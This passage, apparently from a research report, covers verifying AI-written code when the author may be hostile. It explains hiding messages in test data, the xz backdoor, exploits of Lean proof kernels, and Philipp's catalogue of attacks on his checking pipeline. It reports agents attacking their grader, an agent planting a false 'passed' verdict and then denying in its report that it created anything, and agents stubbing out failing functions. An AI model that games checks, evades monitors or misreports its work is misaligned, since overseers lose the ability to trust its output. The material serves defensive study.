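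Even a strong specification can describe the wrong function. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single 2, and the other removes both. A specification can define either reading completely, so mutation testing would not detect that the user wanted the other one.

TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, addresses this by having the user check sample results. It looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and shows the user a possible result to mark as right or wrong. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent. If an untrusted author wrote all the candidates, it could defeat the tool by making them agree on the input that triggers a backdoor, because the tool would then not select that input. Using candidates from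 several unrelated systems would make this harder.

Mutation testing has a similar weakness. Lahiri wants the altered results to resemble natural mistakes, which makes sense when the author is honest. A hostile author can write a specification that is wrong only in one odd case, and a few hundred alterations will probably miss it. But the exception has to appear in the specification, and specifications are often short. A strange condition would stand out in the four lines that specify the largest number in a list, but perhaps not in the 4,088 lines that specify Djinnlang's translator, where the developers noticed four bugs only because a proof failed.

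### Tests as hiding places

Tests have the same problem as specifications, since whoever writes them can leave out the cases that matter. Philipp's agents wrote their own tests, and he warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into both the code and its tests. He didn't audit the tests separately.

But a test suite also has a hiding space, usually a much larger one than the program's. Suppose a suite has a hundred tests for the function that finds the largest number, each with a list of ten whole numbers between 0 and 999. Almost any numbers work equally well, so the author is free to choose them. Each list can hide 99.7 bits, so the suite can hide nearly 10,000 bits, or about 1,200 characters of text, while the function can hide only 26.2 bits. A normaliser that rewrites the function but not the test data therefore leaves nearly all of the hiding space untouched.

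Test data can also carry a backdoor. The best-known case is the compromise of xz, a compression package that many Linux systems include. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on his test machines were using oddly large amounts of processor time. He traced this to xz and announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that somebody had put a backdoor in it. Most of the harmful code was in two compressed files in the project's test folder. Another part was only in the project's release packages, not in its public source code.

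The two test files were a good hiding place because a compression program needs damaged and unusual files to test how it copes with them, and no reviewer can read such a file or say what it ought to contain. Freund added that no test in the first affected version even used the two files. The harm came from the build process, which extracted code from them. Freund found the backdoor while investigating a slowdown, and a more efficient backdoor might have lasted much longer. The backdoor was apparently the work of a person who had earned the other developers' trust, but an AI system that writes a project's tests would have the same opportunity.

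### Separating the authors

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the untrusted author write the specification. For Philipp's hash map, a person wrote the contracts and GNATprove checked the code against them. Philipp also suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose. If SSH had had such a specification, GNATprove would have been unable to prove that the code with the swapped values met it.

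A user without the skill to write a specification could have a different AI system write it. Von Hippel, Dougherty and colleagues imagine a smaller, more controllable model that helps the user decide what the software should do, and a powerful one that writes the code and proofs. The smaller model would still make mistakes in the specification, but they would be less likely to suit the larger one. This advantage disappears if the two models are versions of the same system or can coordinate in advance.

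But the same researchers consider it a misconception that someone can draft a specification independently of the program, because the specification has to refer to what the program does. A separate author therefore needs at least a list of the program's operations and their inputs, and the untrusted author may have designed those. This hardly matters for a sorting function. For an application with hundreds of screens and outside services, the design may already contain most of the decisions a hostile author cares about. Dodds's objection is more basic, since a second author can't write a coherent specification for a system that has none.

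The untrusted author shouldn't be able to change the specification once it is written, no matter who wrote it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) rates it a serious risk that an agent will quietly alter a specification to make a difficult proof succeed. It recommends locking the specification files while the agent works, then running mutation tests and checking for empty specifications before a person reviews them.

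For tests, Philipp suggests having independent agents write programs and tests from the same standard and comparing the results. Engineers have known this technique for decades as N-version programming but mostly found it too expensive, and cheap agents may change that. A user can also mutation-test a suite by planting small faults in the program and counting how many the tests catch. A low count shows that the suite is weak, whether through carelessness or deceit, but a high count doesn't rule out a deliberate gap at a single input.

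The xz case also suggests a rule of accepting only test data that a person can read. If a test needs a damaged compressed file, the author supplies a readable original and a short instruction such as "change byte 40", and a trusted tool produces the file. The build process should also have no access to the test folder. These rules would exclude some useful tests, such as those based on damaged files that users sent in.

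Readable data can still hold a message, as the hundred lists of numbers show. A trusted program can remove the message by generating the lists at random instead, from a starting number that the user picks. The AI system then describes only what kind of list to generate, and the user can add edge cases, such as a list with one element or a list whose numbers are all equal.

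## Does the checker hold against an author that looks for its flaws?

Even if someone trustworthy writes the specification, a program still has to enforce it, such as a compiler that enforces memory safety, a verifier that checks proofs, or a mediator that decides which effects to allow. Engineers built most of these checkers to catch honest mistakes. Honest programmers usually report the checker bugs they run into, but an untrusted author can search for bugs and needs only one it can exploit.

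AI agents have already attacked the programs that check them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), the agents first attacked the program that graded them.

Supporters of proofs argue that a checker can be much smaller than the programs it checks, so people can get it right once and rely on it afterwards. Critics answer that when nobody reads the code, a single flaw in the checker removes all the protection without warning.

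### What a verifier takes on trust

Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, relies on a separate program, the solver z3, to check proofs. To verify a function that finds the largest number in a list, Verus translates the function and its specification into logical formulas that describe a list on which the function fails. z3 then checks whether such a list exists. If z3 returns "satisfiable", it can supply the list, and anyone can try the function on it. A result of "unsatisfiable" means no such list exists, and Verus accepts the function. Dafny, the verifier behind Djinnlang, also uses z3.

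The user therefore trusts the translator, the solver and the compiler that turns the verified source into a running program, all of which are large pieces of software. Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* points out that researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3, and a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" gives the user nothing to inspect.

A solver can make its answer checkable by writing a certificate, a record of the reasoning that led to it. Philipp gives an example with four clauses about two variables, x and y, which can each be true or false:

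1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

No values satisfy all four clauses. Here anyone can confirm this by trying the four combinations, but 100 variables would have about 10³⁰. The certificate needs only two further steps:

- **Step 5 adds the clause "x is true" and cites clauses 1 and 2.** If x were false, clause 1 would require y to be true, and clause 2 would then fail.
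- **Step 6 declares a contradiction and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4.** Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

The checker only follows the citations in order, so it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

Real queries from Verus also involve arithmetic and statements about all numbers. Philipp's agents extended z3 to justify this reasoning too. When z3 can't justify a step, it marks a hole in the certificate, and the checker rejects any argument that depends on the hole.

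A certificate can be valid but for the wrong problem. Philipp found that a new solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it correctly proved a contradiction in a different problem from the one it was given. The checker has to read the original problem itself and compare it with the certificate.

### Checkers that AI agents built

Philipp's study applies "zero trust", a principle from network security, to the whole verification process. He assumes that the AI agents, the solvers and the translation may all be wrong, and that an agent may behave like an adversary rewarded for passing the check. The agents that wrote the code and proofs mostly ran Claude Opus 5.5.

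Each checker starts in Isabelle, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every theorem. The agents define which certificates are valid and prove that an accepted certificate implies a correct answer. Isabelle then generates a reference checker from the definitions. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus. A false certificate has to pass both checkers, except in the group of formats for fixed-width and floating-point numbers, which has only one. The two checkers aren't fully independent, since the agents who write the Rust checker read the Isabelle definitions and almost all the agents use the same model.

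After a human and several reviewing agents have examined a specification, the system freezes it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem but may not edit it. Every finished program comes with a manifest that lists what the user still has to trust, including each escape hatch and unverified parser. A separate tool compares the manifest with the code.

This arrangement was circular at first, because the proof of each Rust checker relied on z3. Philipp then had the checkers certify every answer z3 had given while Verus was verifying the checkers, and he separately validated the last stage of Verus's translation. The earlier stages remain in the trusted base, and he knows of three bugs there that let Verus accept false claims. These bugs don't undermine the certificates, because a checker that doesn't use Verus also has to accept each certificate.

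The checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 crates (Rust packages). Both checkers accepted 3,710, and the single checker for the special number formats accepted the other 16. This took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus took to verify the same code. The crates were 17 of the project's own examples and the three checkers, so these results don't show how much of other people's code the method could handle. In answer-set programming, a method for problems such as choosing the cheapest set of security measures, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs out of 15,693 attempts.

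Testing also exposed soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One proof checker accepted a certificate that stated a contradiction without any reasoning. Another misread certain numbers and confused two variables. Honest users have little reason to submit such certificates, so ordinary use is a poor test of whether a checker is safe against a hostile author. Philipp's verified checkers rejected all the bad certificates.

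### Leaks around the checkers

Philipp next tried to get false claims through his own system. He told AI agents to deceive it, but their safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. He then used a fixed catalogue of planted defects, written by the agent that coordinated the project.

| Type of attack | Attempts | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | – |
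| Error in the translation | 39 | 0 | – |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden escape hatch | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict from trusted printing code | 3 | 3 | 0 |

None of the 44 attacks on the certificates and the translation succeeded, but 14 of the 17 on the surrounding tools did. Philipp counts six leaks. The guard on frozen specifications blocked editing tools but not ordinary shell commands. The search for escape hatches missed some that were in a type of file it didn't scan and others that were split across two lines. Nothing checked whether tests were empty. The program that validated the translation worked, but no rule required anyone to run it.

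The sixth leak was in the code that prints the verdict. A verified checker could correctly reject a false proof, but an unverified function would then print that the proof had passed. One of the autonomous agents had planted this attack before the guardrails stopped it, but claimed in its final report to have created nothing.

Philipp repaired all six leaks, but his first repair to the printing code still let two new variants through. The guards also run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could change a protected file along with the record meant to reveal the change. The study is good evidence that verified checkers are harder to fool than the scripts around them, but weaker evidence about determined attackers, because a catalogue contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

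Philipp described another attack but didn't build it. The checkers' theorem guarantees only that an accepted certificate is correct. A checker could therefore reject valid certificates when its input contained a secret trigger, or copy its input to an outside channel, and still satisfy the theorem. Only a stronger specification would rule out either behavior.

### Finding the escape hatches

Proof languages have escape hatches for legitimate uses, such as postponing a difficult step or connecting verified code to the outside world. A user can forbid them or accept a short list of exceptions, but in either case needs a reliable way to find them. Philipp's tool missed some because it searched the source text.

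It is safer to have the proof system list the assumptions a finished theorem depends on. Lean, a proof assistant that many AI projects use, records these assumptions, called axioms. Three are standard, and a placeholder for a missing proof appears as an extra one. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) applies this check to every proof that compiles, because neither compiling a proof nor searching its text shows which axioms the theorem depends on.

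In the project described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), no human reviews any proof, and proofs may use only Lean's three standard axioms. But Lean's kernel can't check the whole chain from the software to the chip. Two links depend on solvers that compare circuit descriptions, because no general tool exists for importing those descriptions into Lean.

The list of axioms also has to come from a trustworthy source. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) reports that the project's first audit read the list from a build log. The code being checked could write to that log and forge the list, and the audit accepted a proof of a false statement. A separate program now gets the axioms directly from Lean.

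Some escape hatches look like ordinary proof methods. One settles a claim by running compiled code, so the compiler must be trusted too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm used this method to get Lean to display a very short, meaningless "proof" of the theorem as correct. The proof exploited a fault in a function that cuts up text, not in Lean's kernel, and its list of axioms reveals that it relies on compiled code.

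### AI-written proofs in Lean

A Lean file can run any code while it compiles, so a hostile author could use one to tamper with the program that checks the proof.

Lean's developers maintain a stricter tool, Comparator, for proofs from authors who may cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used it to test whether AI systems could solve 68 open mathematical problems. The AI system worked in one container, and only its source text went to a second container with a clean copy of Lean. There Comparator compiled the submission in a sandbox and checked that the theorem and every definition it used were identical to those in a trusted version of the problem. It allowed only the three standard axioms. Lean's kernel then rechecked the whole proof. Adamczewski and Bloom state that one must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

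Two such tools can disagree. *OEIS Open* (2026) used an older tool, SafeVerify, to check Claude Opus 4.8's proofs of 492 conjectures. SafeVerify accepted 147, and Comparator accepted 144. Comparator rejected submissions for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources. The small difference doesn't point to cheating, but using a second tool did reveal defects in the problems.

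Strict checking is also slower, so *AXLE* (2026), a cloud service for checking large numbers of Lean proofs, leaves out some defences against hostile input. Its developers say this rarely matters for typical AI-written proofs and name Comparator among the stricter alternatives. Anyone who doesn't trust a proof's author needs one of those alternatives.

### The bugs of 2026

Comparator doesn't protect against a kernel that accepts false proofs, and researchers found several ways to make the kernel accept them in 2026. Lean's (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1 describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug didn't affect Comparator users, because exploiting it required running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel.

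On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. It exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers acknowledged that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator.

The false proof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel written in a different programming language. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes from the Lean team's account. Nanoda included the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but the copy used was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug, which the proof also exploited. The Lean team fixed its own bug within an hour of the report. The team concluded that independent kernels still help, since the proof had to exploit two different bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

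In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) quotes Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, as saying, "This is going to keep happening." Brossard adds that the hostile code could arrive in an outside package, so an honest project could also end up with false proofs.

In September, Lean's developers fixed three more ways to prove a false statement, all found by OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from the first bug. Nanoda also had the second bug, so it accepted the false proof. The third bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports running programs, and didn't affect kernels built without that runtime.

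A second checker therefore helps, but less against an untrusted author than against random errors. If two checkers each failed independently on one proof in a thousand, both would fail on about one in a million. An untrusted author can raise those odds by looking for a flaw that the checkers share, or by combining one flaw from each, as Kumar's proof did. Checkers with different designs make both strategies harder. Lean's developers list several independent kernels and run a public arena where anyone can submit another, because disagreements between kernels expose bugs.

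*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* gives two other ways to gain confidence in a kernel: proving it correct in another theory, and keeping it small enough for people to check. Volunteers are working on such a proof for lean4lean, a Lean kernel. Lean4lean shared the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" because its developers had copied the relevant part from the official kernel.

Bugs can also be in code that a proof doesn't cover, such as the software the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. A Claude agent ran it 105 million times on unusual inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime and a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files. This is encouraging about the proofs, but a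 hostile author could target the unproved parts.

### A bet on the next false proof

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether someone will post a flawed AI-written proof that passes Comparator within a year. To count, the proof must also withstand at least 48 hours of attention from two or more experienced Lean programmers.

Max bets that an AI will exploit flaws in Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. AI companies increasingly train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and he argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat. Such a model might learn to get invalid proofs past the kernel and to mislead human reviewers too.

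Thomas also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts would notice. An attack on Lean usually needs unusual commands that are easy to search for. Comparator exports the proof as plain data that can't run code, so experts can safely examine it in many ways. For example, when someone converts the faulty definition in the Collatz "disproof" back into source code, Lean reports an error.

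Thomas's argument is persuasive for a famous theorem that experts are eager to examine, but less so for AI-written code that someone accepts because nobody has time to read it. Even if he wins the bet, a false proof about an ordinary program could go unnoticed for months. He also worries about small exploits hidden in very large proofs, and AI systems can easily write proofs too long for anyone to audit.

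### Thompson's argument for coding agents

A checker with flawless source code can still fail if the tools that built it are compromised. Thompson's altered compiler mistranslated certain programs and reinserted the alteration whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so the alteration didn't have to appear in the compiler's source code. A compiler like this could compile a correct proof kernel into a program that accepts a false proof.

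*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) applies the argument to AI systems that write software. Monperrus gave Claude Code a 926-word description of a coding agent, and it wrote a program that matched the description. That program then wrote another working version of itself from the same text. Monperrus warns that a compromise of the model, the service that provides access to it, or the computer could affect every later version without any sign in the description. A model's weights, like a compiled program, are unreadable to people, and an outside company may update them.

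He recommends using one fixed version of the model, running it in a controlled environment and keeping full logs. These measures prevent unannounced changes and help investigators trace problems. They don't show that the chosen version is honest, since a fixed version can be hostile on every run.

A proof protects better, even against a compromised model, if the checker has a separate origin. This protection is lost if the same model writes the checker and nobody else verifies it. Philipp's agents wrote their own checkers, but Isabelle's kernel, which people wrote, checked the central proofs. His two sets of checkers also depend on different compilers, so one altered compiler would not be enough to corrupt both. Monperrus mentions a project that rebuilt the OCaml compiler starting from a much smaller one that people can audit, which reduces the amount of older software users have to trust.

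### Attacking the whole pipeline

Most of the evidence so far comes from testing a single part of the process. Researchers have attacked proof kernels, and Philipp tested his own tools with his own list of attacks. Independent tests of entire pipelines, from the frozen specification to the pass or fail message shown to the user, would help settle the disagreement.

The attackers should be people and AI systems that had no part in building the pipeline. They would try to make it accept a program that breaks its specification, and a separate group would confirm each success by running the program. Guardrails stopped Philipp's agents, so the AI systems would need permission to attack. They would therefore also need strict isolation from the outside world. The guards would have to run where the attacking agents couldn't change them. After each repair, new attackers would try again, because rerunning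 the old attacks would show only that the known leaks are closed.

If well-funded attackers broke only the surrounding scripts, and simple repairs stopped new attackers, supporters could reasonably claim that checkers withstand deliberate attack. If each new generation of models found another flaw in the kernels, a proof would still make attacks harder, but users would need other safeguards too. The testers should report the resources each successful attack required, since a flaw that takes a year of expert work to find is less dangerous than one a model finds overnight. A long run of failed attacks would not establish a failure rate, because the next attacker could try something different.

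## What do the restrictions cost in usefulness?

People will drop a restriction that makes an AI system much less useful, or move to a rival system without it, even if its checker withstands every attack. Adoption therefore depends largely on how much usefulness is lost. Researchers have measured the loss from format rules many times since 2024 but still disagree about its cause. They have tested restricted languages and proofs less, and most of those tests leave out things that make software expensive in practice.

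### How a grammar steers a model

In grammar-constrained generation, also called constrained decoding, the software that picks a model's next token rules out every token that can't lead to a permitted output. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The finished output always fits the grammar, though it may still be wrong.

Suppose a user asks for the position of the largest number in a list of ten. The right answer is 7, and the grammar allows only the numbers from 1 to 10. For the first token, the model gives "7" a probability of 30 per cent and the other permitted numbers 10 per cent in total. The remaining 60 per cent goes to words such as "First", which would begin an explanation. When the software rules out those words, the probability of "7" rises to 75 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.4). But the grammar also prevents the model from comparing the numbers one by one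 before it answers, which might have made it right 95 per cent of the time.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation of why restricting a model to minimal answers can limit the problems it solves. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation it can do for one token. If the grammar allows only yes or no, the model has to finish the whole calculation in one step. No model of this kind can determine in one step, for networks of every size, whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two places, unless two classes of problem that most experts consider different are the same. If the model may write out its working, each token can record one step, and a suitable model can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The proof covers grammars with a finite number of permitted outputs, which include all those that allow only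 minimal answers.

### A disputed finding from 2024

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues presented what they believed was the first systematic study of how format restrictions affect models' performance. In one test, they gave four models school-level maths word problems and asked for the answer in plain text, in JSON with any fields the model chose, or in JSON with prescribed fields. They requested these formats only in the prompt, and no software blocked tokens that broke them.

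| Model | Plain text | JSON, any fields | JSON, prescribed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Some of these losses may have little to do with reasoning. Tam and colleagues also report that about 60 per cent of Haiku's JSON answers to these problems had errors that made them impossible to parse. On another task, which asked for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5's JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model's reasoning came too late to improve its answer.

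Restricting the format helped when the task was to pick from a list. In JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash was much more accurate at choosing among 49 possible diseases, perhaps because it had fewer ways to give an invalid answer.

In November 2024, .txt, a company whose business is structured generation, published a rebuttal by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the structured and unstructured tests had used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts told the model that it "must use the tool" but named no tool and didn't mention JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and the structured version scored slightly higher on all three. On the last-letter task it scored 77 per cent, against 73 for the unstructured version.

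He also showed how much the method of extracting answers affects the scores. One set of recorded plain-text responses scored 35 per cent with a strict search pattern, 57 per cent when another AI model read them, and 61 per cent with more flexible patterns. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, an independent follow-up, found the rebuttal compelling but questioned how far it generalises beyond one small model.

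### Separating the prompt from the grammar

Newer studies separate the effect of asking a model for a format from the effect of blocking tokens that break it, which the 2024 dispute mixed together. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on three reasoning benchmarks and four formats, with and without a grammar to block those tokens. Of the 144 comparisons, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Most of the loss came from the request in the prompt, and the grammar added little. Recent closed models, available only through the developer's service, showed hardly any loss, possibly because many of them reason at length before answering.

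*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) disputes that closed models are immune to the effects of format restrictions. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 percentage points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, when it had to use a structured format. On this view, closed models looked immune because the tests were too easy for them. A small model may be near its limit even on simple tasks. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how a rigid structure can force such a model to fit its reasoning into fields designed for other software, which leads to a wrong answer that is correctly formatted.

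A required format can also make a model worse at checking its own work. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), accuracy fell from 50 to 38 per cent when a model had to put its self-criticism in a fixed structure. The model got 23 questions wrong that it had answered correctly in free text, and 11 right that it had got wrong in free text. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this is weak evidence.

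Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under two conditions a grammar can't make an answer less accurate. The grammar has to permit the right answer, and the comparison has to keep the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning the same. The chance of the right answer under the grammar is then

P_C = P ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

P is the chance that, without the grammar, the model would write the right answer in the expected format. T is the number of tokens in that answer, and each Z is the share of probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at one step. No Z is greater than 1, so P_C is at least P. In the example with the list of ten numbers, P is 0.3 and the only Z is 0.4, so P_C is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The proof doesn't compare this with the 0.95 that the model might reach by working through the list first.

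The experiments used eleven open models with at most 32 billion parameters, much smaller than today's strongest systems. With the same prompt and format, constrained models did at least as well as unconstrained ones. The most reliable gains came from rules about which answers were possible, such as requiring exactly four letters for four names. These rules raised accuracy by up to 17.4 per cent. Requiring four letters also limits a hidden message in the answer to 18.8 bits, ignoring capitals.

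### Reasoning freely before a restricted answer

If the harm comes from reasoning inside the format, the remedy is to let the model reason in free text and restrict only its answer. CRANE, Banerjee and colleagues' method, does this with a pair of markers. The model writes freely until it produces the opening marker, and the software then enforces the grammar until the model produces the closing one. The model can switch between free and restricted text any number of times.

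On mathematics problems that required a formula as the answer, CRANE beat ordinary constrained generation by 3 to 18 percentage points across nine open models. It also beat unconstrained reasoning by 2 to 10 points, partly because the unconstrained models wrote more formulas with syntax errors. But CRANE's outputs are longer. One Qwen model used about 27 tokens per problem when it could write only the formula and 159 with CRANE.

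Other methods switch from free text to the required format at a different point. In the two-step method that Tam and colleagues tested, a model answers in free text and a second request converts the answer to the required format. Nguyen and colleagues found that this nearly doubles the number of tokens. An earlier paper from the same group, *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), has a single model reason freely until a trigger token starts the structured part. This added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests.

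Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, explain why a free draft helps. They measure the distortion from enforcing the grammar as log(1/α), where α is the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens. In the list example, α is 0.4 and the distortion is 1.3 bits. After a draft that ends with the right position, the model might give 98 per cent of its probability to permitted numbers, and the distortion would drop to 0.03 bits.

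This remedy restricts only the answer, so an untrusted author could still hide a message in the reasoning, which has far more room for one. Trusted software therefore has to delete the reasoning or store it where only the user's own monitors can read it. The two-step method needs extra care because another model reads the reasoning and could pick up signals in its tone, as in the loan experiment. Ordinary software that copies out only the marked answer would prevent this. Any fixed release time for answers also has to allow for the longer reasoning.

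Canonical forms mostly avoid the loss of accuracy, because a normaliser works on finished output.

### Type rules during code generation

Software can enforce a programming language's rules in the same way, by blocking tokens that would lead to a program that doesn't compile. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler and colleagues did this for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. They report that the method more than halved compilation errors and consistently produced more working programs.

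Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, reran the method on the same six models and got the opposite result for working programs. The table gives their results on a standard set of 159 short tasks at the least random setting, with a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens per program.

| Model | Passed tests, unconstrained | Passed tests, constrained | Hit the limit, constrained |
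|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 4.4% |

Biagiola and colleagues blame the tool that enforces the types, which rejects some valid TypeScript. For example, TypeScript lets a program call a helper function that is defined further down, but the tool doesn't. A model that would have written such a call must instead continue with text to which it assigns a very low probability, and it may ramble until it runs out of tokens. Hitting the token limit can account for at most about a third of Qwen's ten-point loss, so the tool must also have led Qwen to write programs that fit within the limit but failed the tests.

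This result fits the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, which assumes that the grammar permits the right answer. Biagiola and colleagues also tested complete syntax rules, which accept every valid program. Those rules increased the number of working programs by 2.5 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54 per cent for a 2-billion-parameter model. Incomplete rules reduced the number by as much as 97 per cent.

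A language restricted for safety deliberately leaves out features that the model saw constantly in training. Fine-tuning can help the model adapt. In the TypeScript experiments, it reduced timeouts by 53 to 73 per cent and cases of running out of tokens by 74 to 94 per cent. A user can also let the model write the whole program, then run the checker on it and return any errors to the model for repair. This gives the same guarantee about the finished program without interfering with individual tokens, but it gives an untrusted model feedback on how the checker behaves.

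### The same tasks in Dafny and Verus

*A benchmark for vericoding* includes 157 tasks that nine models attempted in both Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust. The models' 2025 scores show how much the choice of language can matter.

| Model | Solved in Dafny | Solved in Verus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.4% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus | 73.2% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 66.8% | 25.6% |
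| At least one of the nine models | 87.3% | 46.8% |

A user who wanted verified Rust would therefore have got less than half as many working programs from each of these models as a user who accepted Dafny. Verus programs also have to satisfy Rust's ownership rules, and models have probably seen few Verus programs, but the scores don't show which of these matters more. Adding a plain-language description of each task didn't help, and the share of tasks that at least one model solved fell slightly in Dafny and by nine percentage points in Verus.

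In Lean, GPT-5 solved 38.0 per cent of 4,006 tasks, and no other model solved more than 12.7 per cent. The Dafny tasks were different, so these scores don't show that Lean is harder than Dafny. Scores were highest on DafnyBench, where the best model solved 89.2 per cent of 782 tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classes DafnyBench as a test of completing annotations, a narrower job than writing a program and its proof.

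Models have since improved a great deal. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra proved every obligation for Djinnlang's three test programs on the first attempt, at a cost of $3 to $236 per program. Those tasks differ from the 2025 ones, so comparing the results doesn't show how fast models have improved, but the 2025 scores almost certainly understate what current models can do in Dafny.

### Porting Bun to Rust

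Most existing software is written in some other language, and the work of rewriting it has long been a good reason to leave it alone. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports a case where AI greatly reduced that work. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser. Sumner started it in Zig, a low-level language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it grew to 535,496 lines. Memory errors kept causing crashes and leaks. In May 2026, AI agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated the code to Rust in 11 days.

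Sumner first spent about three hours with the model deciding how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust. He tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448, with up to 64 agents at work. One agent wrote each piece, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and kept correcting the program until it passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each of three operating systems.

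The port would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or roughly 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year. The new version fixes 128 bugs. In a test that repeated one job 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one used 609 MB.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story. Willison (2026) confirmed independently that Anthropic's coding tool already includes the Rust version, but that is little evidence about the cost. The conditions were also unusually good, because Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could check the Rust version, and the person in charge knew the program thoroughly. A project with few tests would have had no comparable way to check the translation.

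The port is less reassuring if the AI is an untrusted author. The port added more than a million lines. Sumner read many of them himself but relied mainly on reviewing agents, which used the same model as the agents that wrote the code. At one stage, agents told to make the code compile replaced failing functions with stand-ins. The finished port also had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), despite passing every test.

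One bug came from a check that Rust removes from release builds. The check contained an instruction that the program needed, so the release build broke while the development build worked. An untrusted author could deliberately exploit this, as with undefined behaviour in C. Having an AI port old code to a safer language removes many accidental memory errors, but also gives the AI a chance to rewrite the whole program.

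### Costs that benchmarks miss

Average scores on short exercises leave out the jobs that a restricted tool can't do at all. Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries, including a JavaScript engine and a database. About 4 per cent of its Rust is in unsafe blocks, many of which just call a C library or handle a pointer from C++, so a complete ban on unsafe code would have prevented the port to Rust. Some other restricted tools can't handle large projects yet. The TypeScript tool that Biagiola and colleagues tested doesn't support imports or programmer-defined types, so they couldn't try it on benchmarks based on whole software projects. Djinnlang lacks concurrency.

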